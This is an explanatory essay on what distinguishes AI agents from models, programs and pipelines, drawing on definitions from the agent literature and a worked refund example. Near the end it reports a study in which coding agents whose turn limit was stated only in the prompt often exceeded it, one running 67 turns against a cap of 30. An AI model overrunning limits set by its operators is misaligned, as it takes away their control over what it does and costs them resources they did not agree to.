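# How AI agents differ from models, software and pipelines in operation

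## Models, programs, pipelines and agents

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses an action and ordinary software carries it out in a live setting, such as a shop's order system or a person's inbox. The model then receives the result and chooses again. "Chooses" here means that the model's output determines the next action, and doesn't imply that the model has a mind. Companies began deploying such systems in large numbers in late 2023, and by late 2025 their main business uses were writing software and answering customers.

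People use "AI" to mean several different things. Someone who says "the AI refunded my order" may be describing a trained model, a script that contains no model, a fixed series of steps that includes a model, or an agent. Product names don't help much. For example, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* explains that OpenAI uses "Codex" as the name for a whole suite of coding agents.

### The four objects

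A model is a trained function that maps an input to an output and runs only when other software calls it. Most models in today's agents are large language models, which developers train on very large amounts of text and which take text as input and produce text as output. A call doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers set during training, which is why *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) calls a bare model a "stateless inference engine". A chatbot can refer to earlier messages because the software around the model sends them again with each new one.

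A program is software that responds to each situation with rules people wrote in advance. *Agentic Software* (Cao, 2026) similarly defines traditional software as a set of decision rules that engineers must finish writing before the system receives any input. A program can run for years, store a lot of data and act on a timer without anyone operating it. Its rules may combine in ways that surprise the people who wrote them (most bugs are of this kind), but people can read all of the rules before the program runs.

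A pipeline is a set of processing steps whose order and branches people fix in advance. Some of the steps may call a model. Anthropic's developer guide *Building effective agents* calls this a "workflow". One of its examples is a system that sorts customer messages by type, such as refund requests, and sends each type to its own process. The model's output can affect which of the predefined branches runs.

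An agent is a model placed in a loop with tools and a goal. The software that runs the loop is called the harness. It gives the model its context, which is the text the model receives, and carries out its tool calls, which are requests to read or change something outside the model. Researchers disagree about how much of this a system must have to be called an agent. Foster and Cao each list four parts, and the model is at most one of them. Foster lists a goal, a memory, an interface to the environment and a component that generates courses of action. Cao lists a language model, tools, a memory and a planning mechanism, and leaves the goal in the user's request.

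| | What it contains | What starts it | What it keeps between calls | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Parameters that training set | A call from other software | Nothing | Nothing; it returns an output |
| Program | Rules that people wrote | A user, a timer or another program | Whatever its authors chose to store | Whatever its code reaches |
| Pipeline | Steps in a fixed order, some calling a model | An incoming item or a schedule | Whatever its steps write down | Whatever its fixed steps reach |
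| Agent | A model, a harness, tools, a goal and usually a memory | A request, an event or a standing assignment | The run so far, plus any stored memory | Whatever its tools and permissions reach |

In its account of Codex, OpenAI uses "harness" as another word for the agent. The narrower sense, meaning only the software that calls the model, is more useful because that software can't do anything without a model.

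### One refund request, handled four ways

Suppose a customer emails an online shop to say that the kettle she bought arrived cracked and she wants her money back. She gives no order number, and her email address is different from the one on the order.

The first case is a model alone. The shop's mail software sends her message to a language model with the instruction to label it as a refund request, a delivery question or something else. The model returns "refund request" and does nothing more. No money moves and no reply goes out until a member of staff or other software reads the label and acts on it. The harm from a wrong label depends on what that person or software does with it.

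The program consists of a web form and a few written rules, with no model. The form has a box for the order number and a menu of reasons. If the shop delivered the item within the last 30 days, the price was under $100 and the reason is "damaged", the program refunds the customer and sends a standard email. It puts every other case in a queue for staff. Unlike the model, the program can move money, and it does so at any hour without supervision. But it can't interpret the customer's email, so she has to find her order number and fill in the form.

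In the pipeline, her email starts the process. The first step calls the same model for the same label. Because the label is "refund request", the second step looks up the latest order under the sender's address, the third applies the shop's written rules, and the fourth either pays the refund or hands the case to staff. The lookup finds nothing because her order is under a different address. The builder planned for this, so the pipeline sends the case to the staff queue. The model runs only once, at the step where the builder put it.

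The agent uses the same model, but with the goal "resolve this request", a copy of the shop's refund policy, and tools to read orders, send email and issue refunds. Its first lookup also comes back empty, but the empty result returns to the model as new input. Although nobody wrote a rule for this case, the model's next output might be a search under the customer's name or an email asking her for the order number. If it emails her and she answers the next day, the harness loads the saved messages and a second lookup finds a $40 kettle. The model then requests the refund, followed by a short note telling her about it.

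The agent serves this customer better, but the same flexibility would also let it pay a stranger who had obtained someone else's order number. The less flexible pipeline would have left that case to a person. Commercial versions add a check before the agent acts. *Introducing OpenAI Presence* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a customer-service agent product that can verify the customer, look up the account, apply the company's policy and take an approved action. Presence answers OpenAI's own English-language support line, where it resolves 75% of incoming issues without human help.

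### One turn of the loop

The refund agent's run took several turns of its loop. At the start of the first turn, the harness assembled the context, which included the shop's instructions (the goal and the refund policy), a description of each tool and the details it needs, the customer's message, and any stored notes about her.

The harness then calls the model, which returns either a message for a person or a tool call. A tool call is a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details. Here it names the order-reading tool and gives the customer's email address. So far the model has only produced text, as it did when it produced a label, and nothing has happened in the shop.

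The harness then acts on that text by checking that this agent may use this tool and running the query against the order database. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes the same division of work in Codex, where the model reasons at each step and the harness executes commands, collects their outputs and manages permissions.

The result, "no orders under this address", goes into the context after the tool call. Because the last output was a tool call, the harness continues and sends the model the same text as before, with the call and its result added at the end. If the output had been a message with no tool call, the harness would have delivered it and stopped. Developers commonly add another stopping rule. Anthropic's example is a maximum number of iterations, which prevents a model that keeps requesting tools from running up costs indefinitely.

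Cao writes the cycle in two lines:

*a*ₜ ← *M*(*s*ₜ, memory)

*s*ₜ₊₁ ← exec(*a*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is the state of the system at step *t*, *M* is the model and *a*ₜ is the action it outputs. The model computes the first line. The harness and whatever the action affects carry out the second, which produces the state for the next step. A real model receives only what the harness has put into the context, not the whole state as the notation implies. The kettle order was in the shop's database from the beginning, under the other address, but it could not affect the model's output until a tool call brought it into the context.

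A single request can set off a long series of such turns. In ByteByteGo's example, a user asks Codex to fix a bug in a login module. The agent may open several files, run the project's tests to find what is broken, change the code, run the tests again, correct a formatting error and run the tests once more before it finishes. The full sequence of observations, choices and actions in one run is the agent's trajectory, and the harness's stored record of it is the trace.

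The model's text may also not match the state of the world. In its guidance on evaluating agents, Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends its run with the words "Your flight has been booked". The flight is booked only if the reservation is in the airline's database. Likewise, an agent may email the kettle's owner that her refund is on its way, but she gets the money only if the model also outputs a refund call and the harness carries it out.

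### Agents in use in late 2026

OpenAI's Dots, launched in September 2026, show how wide an agent's range of actions has become. A dot is a personal agent inside ChatGPT. According to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, each dot has its own cloud computer and web browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. In one launch demonstration, a dot checked the calendar of a user who was working through dinner and suggested two food deliveries with prices. After the user picked one, the dot pulled up the order and waited for approval before placing it.

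Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that dots can browse, send email and make purchases, but only through accounts and services the user has given them access to. Some of these actions wait for a person's approval. Keverenge (2026) writes in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that US subscribers can approve a dot's purchases through a payment feature called ChatGPT Wallet. When a dot does unprompted background research, it uses read-only tools.

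OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes the refund case from the customer's side. A television that the user bought a few weeks earlier has gone on sale for $300 less. The dot detects the price cut, checks the store's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The store may well have its own agent to answer the request.

### What does the acting

The model that labelled the customer's email and the model behind the $40 refund have the same parameters. The second case was different for the shop only because of the parts around the model: a loop that called it again, tools that reached the order database and the payment system, a saved record of the first day's messages, and permission to spend money. The agent is therefore the model together with its harness, tools, memory and permissions. When Anthropic evaluates "an agent", it evaluates the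 harness and the model working together.

So a change to any of these parts changes the actor, even if nobody touches the model. Anthropic's engineers found that a coding agent made mistakes with file locations when it had moved out of the project's main folder, because its tools accepted locations relative to the current folder. They changed the tools to require full locations, and the model then used them "flawlessly". This is one team's anecdote, reported without error counts, but the agent's behaviour changed while the model stayed the same.

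Permissions work in the same way. Without the refund tool, the shop's agent can still read orders and write to customers, but a person has to pay the refund. If the tool instead has a $50 limit, the agent can refund the kettle on its own but not a $300 television. An agent's authority is what it has the right to do, as distinct from what it is able to do. Memory can also change the outcome. If a stored note recorded that this customer had already received a refund for the same kettle, the note would enter the context on the first turn, and the model might never request the payment.

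The model can also be replaced. InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) reports that the Codex harness can run with models from different makers. Replacing the model can disrupt parts of the agent that nobody meant to change. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) points out that harnesses build in assumptions about what a model can't do unaided, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. A step added to make up for a model's weakness may be unnecessary a year later.

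Some changes will make no visible difference. For example, a harness that stores its traces in a new file format should issue the same refunds as before. But examining the model alone can't show which changes are harmless, because their effects depend on how the model and harness work together.

Dots launched on GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's top model at the time. Forlini reports that in November 2026 OpenAI began routing different tasks to different models to save computing power. The user still has one dot, with one name and the same connected accounts, but the model that chooses its actions can vary from task to task.

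## Acting on an environment over time

The refund agent searched a database, wrote to the customer and acted on her reply. Researchers defined agents by this kind of exchange with an environment long before language models could take part in one. *Intelligent Agents* (Russell and Norvig, 1995), a chapter of a widely used AI textbook, defines an agent very broadly, as whatever someone could regard as using sensors to perceive its surroundings and effectors to act on them. A person perceives with eyes and acts with hands, while a robot uses cameras and motors. A later edition of the chapter explains that software receives keystrokes, files and network packets, and acts by displaying text, writing files and sending packets.

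Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, objected that this definition can fail to exclude any program. If a program's environment is whatever supplies its input and takes its output, then reading input is sensing, producing output is acting, and every program is an agent.

Franklin and Graesser reviewed ten current definitions of an agent and tested several of them on a payroll program. An IBM paper required only "some degree of independence", and they wondered whether a payroll program that called itself on a certain day of the month would qualify. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, listed four properties of an agent. It operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state (autonomy). It also interacts with other agents and possibly people (social ability), responds in good time to changes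 in its environment (reactivity), and takes the initiative toward goals (pro-activeness). Wooldridge and Jennings called this the "weak" notion of agency, because some AI researchers also describe agents in terms of beliefs and intentions. Franklin and Graesser were unsure whether even these four properties excluded a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive language for communicating.

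### Franklin and Graesser's definition

Their own definition restricts what counts as sensing, acting and having an environment. An agent sits within an environment and forms part of it, so whether something is an agent can change with its surroundings. For example, a robot with only visual sensors isn't an agent in the dark. The agent senses the environment and acts on it without anyone having to feed it input or interpret its output. It does so over time, not just once, which is continuity. It also pursues its own agenda, which can be a goal that a designer built in as much as an animal's evolved drives. Finally, its actions affect what it senses later, which is feedback.

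The payroll program fails the tests of both feedback and continuity. It reads hours and issues payments, but the payments don't normally change the hours it will read next month. After each run it "goes into a coma, waiting to be called again". Franklin and Graesser argue that most ordinary programs fail at least one of these tests, however broadly one defines their environment.

For the same reasons, a spell checker that runs on request isn't an agent. But one that corrects mistakes as a person types "might well be an agent", because it keeps running and each correction changes the text it monitors. Both correct spelling, so the task alone doesn't determine whether software is an agent.

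A thermostat meets every condition in Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent. It senses the temperature of a room and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser accepted that thermostats and bacteria might count as agents as a risk of committing to a definition.

They also listed nine properties that other researchers had associated with agents. Under their definition, every agent must be reactive, autonomous, goal-oriented and temporally continuous. The other five properties are optional and sort agents into kinds. An agent may communicate, learn, move between machines, have a "character" (a believable personality) or be flexible, meaning that its actions "are not scripted". Unscripted action is therefore optional, though many people today would expect it to be the main mark of an agent. A thermostat fits the list less well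 than it fits the definition, because the list says a goal-oriented system must do more than act in response to its environment, and a thermostat only responds to the room.

### Newer cases

The table applies the conditions to today's common systems. It leaves out the agenda condition because every system in it serves a purpose that someone gave it.

| System | Senses and acts without a go-between | Continues over time | Affects what it senses later |
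|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Payroll job on a timer | Yes | Only as separate runs | Not normally |
| Recommender | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model answering one question | No | No | No |
| Chatbot that remembers | Depends on what its environment is | Yes, while its software keeps the messages | Yes, through the user |
| Refund pipeline | Yes | Only as separate runs | Not as built |
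| Refund agent | Yes | Yes, with pauses | Yes |

If the payroll program runs on a timer, nobody has to start it. This change matters less than it may seem, because waiting for a trigger can't disqualify a system from being an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that most language-model agents still depend on a prompt, a schedule or some other initiating event. The refund agent, for example, stopped after emailing the customer and ran again when she replied. Franklin and Graesser's list describes temporal continuity as being "a continuously running process", and by that wording neither the refund agent nor the payroll job would qualify.

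A better test is whether a later run takes up what an earlier one left unfinished. The refund agent's second run continued the first day's case, whereas March's payroll run doesn't finish anything that February's left open. *Synergy* (2026), which presents a general-purpose agent, similarly argues that an agent that disappears between calls may keep its data and still not seem like a continuing participant. Its agent therefore keeps a lasting agenda, whose items wake it at a set time or when some event occurs.

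It is also unclear whether a payroll program receives feedback. Suppose the program calculates tax from each worker's pay for the year so far, using a total that it updated last month. Its earlier output is now part of its input. This is feedback if the file of totals belongs to the environment but just memory if it belongs to the program, and the definition doesn't specify where the boundary between the two lies.

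A recommender, the software that selects which products or videos a site shows each visitor, has feedback under any definition of the term. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes two ways it can arise. The system may take as input how long someone looked at an item, which depends on what it recommended before. Its recommendations may also affect the data that developers later use to retrain it.

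The effect on the environment can be large. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated an online shop that periodically retrained its recommender on customers' purchases. With most recommenders tested, this feedback loop concentrated purchases on a small set of items. The effect may be larger or smaller in real shops because the customers were simulated, but real recommenders also learn from choices they have influenced.

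Yet a recommender can be a very simple pipeline. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) models one that scores the items for each user and returns those with the highest scores. These steps stay the same however much shoppers' behaviour changes. Such a recommender meets all of Franklin and Graesser's conditions without choosing what kind of step to take next.

A model answering one question is at the other extreme. In *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge calls a system "functional" if it takes an input *x* and returns *f*(*x*), as a compiler does. A single model call has the same form. The model itself keeps nothing for the next call, although Anthropic is trying out a feature that holds a conversation on its servers for up to five minutes after the last request. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, adding each piece to the input for the next, but this loop ends with the answer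 and changes nothing outside it.

The thermostat keeps no record of the past either. Wooldridge writes it as a function from the current state of the environment to an action, and writes the environment as a second function:

*action*: *S* → *A*

*env*: *S* × *A* → ℘(*S*)

*S* is the set of possible states and *A* the set of possible actions. Given a state and an action, *env* returns the set of states that could follow. There may be several, because turning on the heating won't necessarily warm a room whose door is open. In this notation, feedback requires that different actions can lead to different later states, and that the system can sense the difference. The thermostat has feedback because someone has mounted it in a room and wired it to a heater. Without that connection, it would do nothing, like a model that no one calls. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts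 Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) also compares language models with thermostats, saying that a bare model lacks the thermostat's sensor and switch and that a person usually connects it to the world. In the refund agent, the harness makes that connection.

Russell and Norvig's broader definition doesn't require feedback. The later edition's examples of agents include a system that only categorises satellite images. It calls such tasks episodic because each involves a single observation and a single action, which doesn't affect the next task. For example, when an inspector on an assembly line rejects one part, that doesn't affect whether the next is defective. In sequential tasks, such as chess, the current decision can affect all later ones. The same work can be either, depending on how the task is defined. Medical diagnosis is episodic if the task is to pick a disease based on a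 list of symptoms, and sequential if it includes ordering tests and following the patient's progress. Likewise, labelling the kettle email is episodic and resolving it is sequential, although the same model does both.

A chatbot with memory is harder to classify. Its replies influence what the user types next, and the software around the model carries the conversation forward. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) argues that carrying text forward or retrieving notes can "stage continuity" without giving a system a lasting identity that constrains its later answers. Such an identity is a reasonable requirement for a companion or adviser, but Franklin and Graesser require much less, and a thermostat acts over time without one.

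A shop's chatbot with no tools is hard to classify as an agent because a person stands between it and the shop's orders. *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development* (Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge, 1998) argues that MYCIN, an early program that advised doctors on blood infections, was not situated in any environment, because a user typed in the facts and it only gave advice. The textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, however, counts even a diagnostic adviser whose perceptions and actions pass through people as an agent. Both positions are easier to understand once the environment is specified. The chatbot acts on the conversation, where its user is the environment. It doesn't act on the shop's orders, because a person has to look them up and change them.

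The refund pipeline reads the inbox and pays customers directly, but it treats each email as a separate case. With one more step, it could email a customer whose order it can't find to ask for the order number, then restart the lookup when the customer replies. The pipeline would then continue a case over several days and respond to the results of its own messages, but people would still have fixed every step and branch in advance.

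Feedback and continuity therefore distinguish an agent from a model that someone calls once, but not from every pipeline or program. Sensing and acting without help doesn't distinguish it from all of them either. Having an agenda excludes very little, since a designer's purpose counts as one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) claims somewhat more for the closed loop between a system and its environment. It says the loop distinguishes agents from single model calls and also from fixed automation scripts "that do not revise behavior as observations change". But the loop excludes only scripts that ignore the results of their actions. The extended pipeline always follows its script, and it still changes what it does when a reply arrives.

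### Thermostats and the use of a broad definition

Franklin and Graesser's definition counts thermostats as agents, and they conceded that the class was "no doubt" too large to be useful as it stood. They said they had meant to define the broadest class of agents, which others could subdivide by adding properties. Mathematicians similarly define a very general kind of space and then study narrower kinds that meet further conditions. A researcher could likewise speak of mobile agents, or of mobile agents that learn, and readers would know what the kinds had in common.

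This answers the complaint about the definition, but it relies mostly on the added properties to distinguish agents from other systems. The refund agent differs from both the thermostat and the extended pipeline in its flexibility, an optional property, because nobody scripted its search under the customer's name. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) also observes that a thermostat would qualify under the traditional definition, and that people now use the word more narrowly for systems built on language models. Many researchers treat being an agent as a matter of degree, and a system is "more agentic" if, among other things, a language model directs the order of its steps.

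Specialists have also drawn the line in different places because they define "agent" differently. Wooldridge's chapter classes thermostats, and a small program that watches for new email, as agents but not intelligent ones. His 1998 paper with Jennings and Sycara describes the same two examples as situated and autonomous, but does not count them as agents because they lack flexibility.

Russell and Norvig meant "agent" as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. In the 1995 edition, they point out that even a clock can count as a degenerate agent, one that senses nothing but usually does the right thing. In the later edition, they use the example of a pocket calculator, which someone could describe as choosing to display "4" on receiving "2 + 2 =", though this hardly helps anyone understand the calculator.

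*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system has agency depends on choices such as where to draw its boundary and which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation. People who make different choices may therefore disagree about the same thermostat. The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues say that a formal proof is still to come. The payroll program's file of running totals is an example of the boundary problem.

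Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. They propose instead that a system can have agency only if the way it transforms inputs changes with its own past activity, which excludes thermostats. This criterion replaces feedback through the environment with adaptation inside the system. It still depends partly on how the system is described, since they list on/off thermostats among memoryless systems but "Bang Bang" thermostats, which also switch fully on or off, among systems with internal states.

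Asking whether it is useful to describe a system as an agent is more practical than drawing a fixed line or leaving the choice of frame open. Wooldridge and Jennings borrow an example from Yoav Shoham, who observed that one could coherently describe a light switch as a cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes someone wants it to. This description "does not buy us anything", because people already have a simpler mechanical explanation. The thermostat is much the same. Wooldridge gives its entire decision procedure in two rules, which are enough to predict what it will do: if the room is too cold, turn the heating on; if the temperature is fine, turn it off. The refund agent has no such list of rules for when its first lookup comes back empty, so it is more helpful to predict its next step from its goal, its tools and what it has found so far.

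## Who decides the next step

Control flow is the order in which steps run and the conditions that decide which runs next. People fix it beforehand in a pipeline, while in an agent the model chooses it during the run. Engineers now use this difference more than any other to tell agents from pipelines. When the refund agent's first lookup came back empty, the model's next output determined what happened to the case, whereas the refund pipeline's builder had already decided to send such cases to staff.

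### Workflows and agents

The best-known statement of this criterion is in *Building effective agents*, which Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang wrote for Anthropic in December 2024. Some of Anthropic's customers used "agent" for systems that worked independently for long periods, and others for systems that followed a set procedure. Schluntz and Zhang called all of them "agentic systems" and divided them into workflows and agents. In a workflow, their word for a pipeline, prewritten code controls the calls to models and tools, while in an agent the models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage".

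Others had already made a similar distinction. In February 2024, Zaharia and colleagues asked, in an article that AIhub republished, whether a system's "control logic" should be ordinary code that calls a model or whether a model should drive it. Later that year, LangChain's *What is an agent?* defined an agent as a system that uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* likewise doesn't count applications as agents if they contain a model but don't use it to control how the work proceeds. By November 2026, *Inference after coding agents* was describing this as the usual meaning of "agent".

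Anthropic's guide describes five kinds of workflow. Code can pass one model call's output to the next, send different inputs to different processes (routing), or run several calls at once and combine the results. It can also alternate between a call that writes a draft and a call that criticises it, or have a central model split a task into subtasks for other calls. The drafting workflow loops, as an agent does, but the code sets in advance what happens on each turn.

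Routing is a harder case because the model's output does decide which step runs next. When the refund pipeline's model labels the kettle email "refund request", the label selects the branch. LangChain concedes that a simple router meets its definition of an agent, although it doesn't match what most people mean by the word. A router's model picks from a list of options that people wrote, as an agent's model does, but it has no further influence after it chooses the label. If a developer sent the result of every branch back to the model and let it pick again or stop, the router would become an agent.

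In LangChain's more recent account, *What is an AI agent?*, Ou (2026) divides the criterion into three questions: who decides the output of each step, who decides which step comes next, and who decides what steps are available. In a handwritten program, people decide all three. In a single model call or a fixed chain of calls, the model decides only the outputs. In a router, the model also chooses the next step once, and in a system that can loop, it can do so many times. At the top of Ou's scale, the model also makes its own tools, as in Voyager, an agent that learned skills in the game Minecraft and reused them in later runs.

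Products sold or published as agents vary widely on this scale. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) uses the source code of 13 open-source coding agents to classify them by who decides what happens next. In Aider, the user decides, because the model has no tools and can't open a file that the user hasn't supplied. In Agentless, code decides, running ten stages in a fixed order without returning to an earlier one. The stages narrow the search for a bug from files to functions to lines, then generate 20 candidate fixes by default and choose one by majority vote. In nine of the 13, including Codex, the model selects the tools and controls the search.

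Letting the model decide the next step doesn't always produce better work. Rombaut notes that Agentless showed that a fixed pipeline could match or exceed agents on SWE-bench, a test built from real software bugs. Models were much weaker then than they are today, but the result shows that the criterion of who decides the next step describes how a system works without measuring its quality.

Who decides the next step affects how people change the system. *Agentic Software Engineering* (Hassan, Li and colleagues, 2025) interprets Anthropic's distinction as one between executing a given plan and forming one. Developers have to edit a workflow's code to adapt it, but they can redirect an agent in ordinary language. If the shop decides to offer a replacement before a refund, the pipeline needs a new branch. The agent may need only a new sentence in its instructions and a tool that can order replacements.

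### Executing a policy and generating one

Foster describes the difference in terms of policies, where a policy is the mapping from what a system observes to what it does. Most automated systems execute a policy that people specified beforehand, while today's agents generate one as they run.

One of Foster's examples is a Kubernetes operator. Kubernetes is software that runs other programs across many computers, and an operator compares the state of those programs with the state someone asked for. If a shop has specified five copies of its website and only four are running, the operator starts another. It may do this for years without supervision, but a developer wrote that response in advance. An automated trading system similarly follows strategies that analysts defined.

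Executing a fixed policy can still have surprising results. In the 2010 Flash Crash, automated traders reacted to one another and amplified a market collapse. Foster's distinction therefore rests on whether the designers specified the responses that produced a system's behaviour, not on whether they foresaw that behaviour.

In Foster's notation, a policy is a function

π: *H* → *A*

where *H* is the set of possible histories, each a sequence of observations and actions, and *A* is the set of available actions. The author of a pipeline writes π directly. An agent contains a policy generator, Π, which produces π in light of a goal and a memory and may revise it after every observation. It is one of the four parts that Foster requires of an agent, (*G*, Π, *M*, *E*):

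- *G* is the goal, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is the policy generator. It can output a whole plan, a single action, a plan with conditions, or a revised subgoal.
- *M* is memory, which lasts from one interaction to the next and influences later behaviour.
- *E* is the interface to the environment, made up of the actions the agent can take and the observations it can receive.

For the refund agent, *G* is "resolve this request" plus the shop's refund policy, and Π is the model running in its loop. *M* holds the saved messages and any notes about the customer, and *E* is the set of tools for reading orders, sending email and issuing refunds.

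The definition excludes a robot that follows a set trajectory and the Kubernetes operator, whose policy is fixed. It also excludes a bare language model, which lacks *G* and *M*. Foster calls the four parts a "conceptual decomposition" and doesn't offer them as a formal model. He leaves open what form the histories take and when a goal counts as satisfied, so borderline cases still require judgement.

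He also treats the difference as a continuum with four positions, each leaving more to be decided during the run than the one before. The examples below are based on his descriptions.

| Position | Example | What people settle beforehand | What the run settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed procedure | A robot on a set trajectory | Every movement | Nothing |
| Parameterised policy | An adaptive controller | The form of the control rule | The numbers in the rule |
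| Planner or synthesiser | Remote Agent, which planned for a spacecraft | The possible states, the actions and their effects | The plan |
| Open-ended policy generator | The refund agent | Tools, permissions and instructions | The steps, their order and when to stop |

Foster reserves the word "agency" for the far end, where most of the behaviour is determined during the run. Even there, the tools, permissions and computing power that people provide limit what the agent can do. Moving towards that end also changes what testers can check before deployment, because they no longer have a finished policy to examine.

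### Eight paths and a trillion

Counting the possible paths shows how much an agent's run leaves open. The shop's written rules contain three yes/no questions, about the delivery date, the price and the customer's reason. A pipeline that checks all three has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One ends in a refund and the other seven lead to the staff queue. A tester could try all eight in a few minutes.

A larger version of the refund agent might have 10 tools and make 12 tool calls in a run. With 10 options at every step, there are 10¹², or a trillion, possible sequences of tools. Trying them all at one per second would take more than 31,000 years. This count leaves out the arguments, the details the model fills in for each call. An order search can use any name or address, and an email can contain any text, so the number of distinct runs is far larger.

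Most of these sequences are absurd (one issues 12 refunds in a row), and a capable model would almost never produce them. Ordinary programs can also have a large number of paths. A program with 40 independent yes/no branches has 2⁴⁰ paths, about 1.1 trillion, and many programs have more branches than that. But someone wrote a condition for each of those branches, and an engineer can read and test the conditions one at a time. The refund agent has no such condition for when to search by name and when to email the customer instead.

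Two runs on the same task can also take different paths. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026) describes how small differences in a coding agent's early searches or summaries can lead it to different parts of a program. Developers normally run the agent once, so they see only one of the paths it might have taken.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), based on a survey and interviews with teams that had deployed agents, found that 68% of the agents executed fewer than 10 steps before requiring human intervention, and 47% fewer than five. An agent with 10 tools has 10,000 possible sequences of tools over four calls, compared with a trillion over 12. Even 10,000 is too many for anyone to have written a response to each.

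### The model as a fixed function

One objection to Foster's distinction is that agents don't generate policies at all. A model's parameters stay the same throughout a run, and the harness is ordinary code. Together they form one fixed mapping from history to action, which can be written as

π(*h*) = *f*(*c*(*h*))

where *h* is the history so far, *c* is the harness's procedure for turning it into context, and *f* is the model. If the model's output involves chance, the mapping gives probabilities instead of a single action, but it is no less fixed. It existed before the kettle arrived cracked. On this argument, the refund agent executes a policy just as the pipeline does, and its policy is merely much bigger.

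Foster accepts the premise, noting that a foundation model (a large model trained on broad data) is a fixed function when it runs. He replies that the designers didn't have to list the relevant behaviours or describe how each action would change the state of the task. A developer can point to the line of pipeline code that handles an empty lookup but not to a corresponding part of the refund agent's model, so the practical way to learn what the agent will do with this customer's email is to run it.

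That reply is sound, but it narrows what "generate" can mean. Foster writes that the agent's course of action "did not exist before the goal was specified". The function that would produce the plan already existed, though, even if no plan had been written. Generation doesn't require randomness either, since a model that gave the same answer every time could still produce a plan that nobody had supplied. The distinction therefore concerns what people had decided and could read in advance. It doesn't show that an agent acts independently of its parameters.

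Programs that learn to play chess show why unreadable parameters aren't enough for Foster's purposes. Such a program can make moves its designers never anticipated, and nobody can find the rule behind a given move in its parameters. Foster grants that such programs complicate his distinction. But a typical chess program's designers supply all the legal moves and the effect of each, whereas nobody gives the refund agent a complete account of what may happen when it emails a customer.

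### Planners before language models

Software chose its own order of steps long before language models did. NASA's Remote Agent, which ran on the Deep Space 1 probe in 1999, built plans from its goals and the changing condition of the spacecraft. Foster first describes autonomous spacecraft as following mission plans with predefined branches, but later acknowledges that Remote Agent did more. Remote Agent meets the control-flow criterion as clearly as the refund agent does, and LangChain's and Anthropic's definitions exclude it only because they specify a language model.

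Foster locates the difference in what he calls the "action–model boundary". Before a classical planner runs, engineers must give it a formal description of the possible states, a list of actions with the effects of each, and a formal goal. For the shop, one entry might be:

*search by name*: requires that the customer's name is known; makes the order known if there is a match

With enough entries of this kind, a planner could respond to the empty lookup by searching under the customer's name, even though nobody had scripted that response. If that search also fails, the customer might write, "My husband ordered it, try his work email." The planner can use this information only if the engineers provided for orders placed by relatives and for a way to extract the fact from the message, whereas a language model can take it directly from the text and search again.

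According to Foster, the planner's main difficulty was searching within the description engineers had given it. While acting, today's agent must also work out which observations matter, what a tool will do and whether it can undo an action.

This difference is real but one of degree, because the refund agent's developers also describe the tools and their effects, though in prose and less completely. A formal description also has an advantage, since a classical planner can guarantee that a plan is valid if the description is correct. Foster notes that plans from language models may be neither sound nor complete, meaning that a plan may fail to reach the goal and that the model may miss a plan that would. Planning during the run is an older technique, and the refund agent's advance is the range of situations it can plan for without a formal description.

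### An agent as ordinary software

Many engineers would object that an agent is only a loop around a model call, so existing software engineering already covers it. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) gives good evidence for the first claim. It presents Ark, a small coding agent for teaching and research. Ark's loop works like the refund agent's and takes up only 18 of the codebase's 1,471 lines. With a small commercial model, Ark solved 8 of the 10 programming tasks that Valente set.

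Commercial agents have more code but much the same loop. *Harness Engineering* (2026) compared the source code of eleven coding agents and found a plain cycle of action and observation in nine of them. *Dive into Claude Code* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also found a simple loop at the centre of Anthropic's coding agent. It cites a community estimate that about 1.6% of the agent's code is AI decision logic and the rest handles supporting work such as permissions, storage, context management and error recovery.

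Software has also long let something outside the code choose the next step. Customers' clicks determine the order of pages in an online shop, and the possible sequences of clicks exceed a trillion. Web browsers run code from sites that the browsers' developers have never seen. Engineers handle such cases by checking inputs, limiting what outside code can reach and recording what happens. They could treat the model's output as another unpredictable input and apply the same methods.

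This argument is largely right about enforcing limits. *Designing Collaborative AI-Driven Workflows for Scientific Software Engineering* (2026) compares similar loops in two systems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. One system, CodeScribe, enforced its rules in code by capping turns, checking for repeated tool calls and protecting certain files. The other, built on Claude Code, only stated its rules in the prompt. Its agents often exceeded the limit of 30 turns, and one reached 67, while CodeScribe's agents kept to their limits. The comparison covered only eight cases of one system and three of the other, and the systems also used memory differently. Still, an agent can't exceed a cap that the harness enforces, whatever the model outputs.

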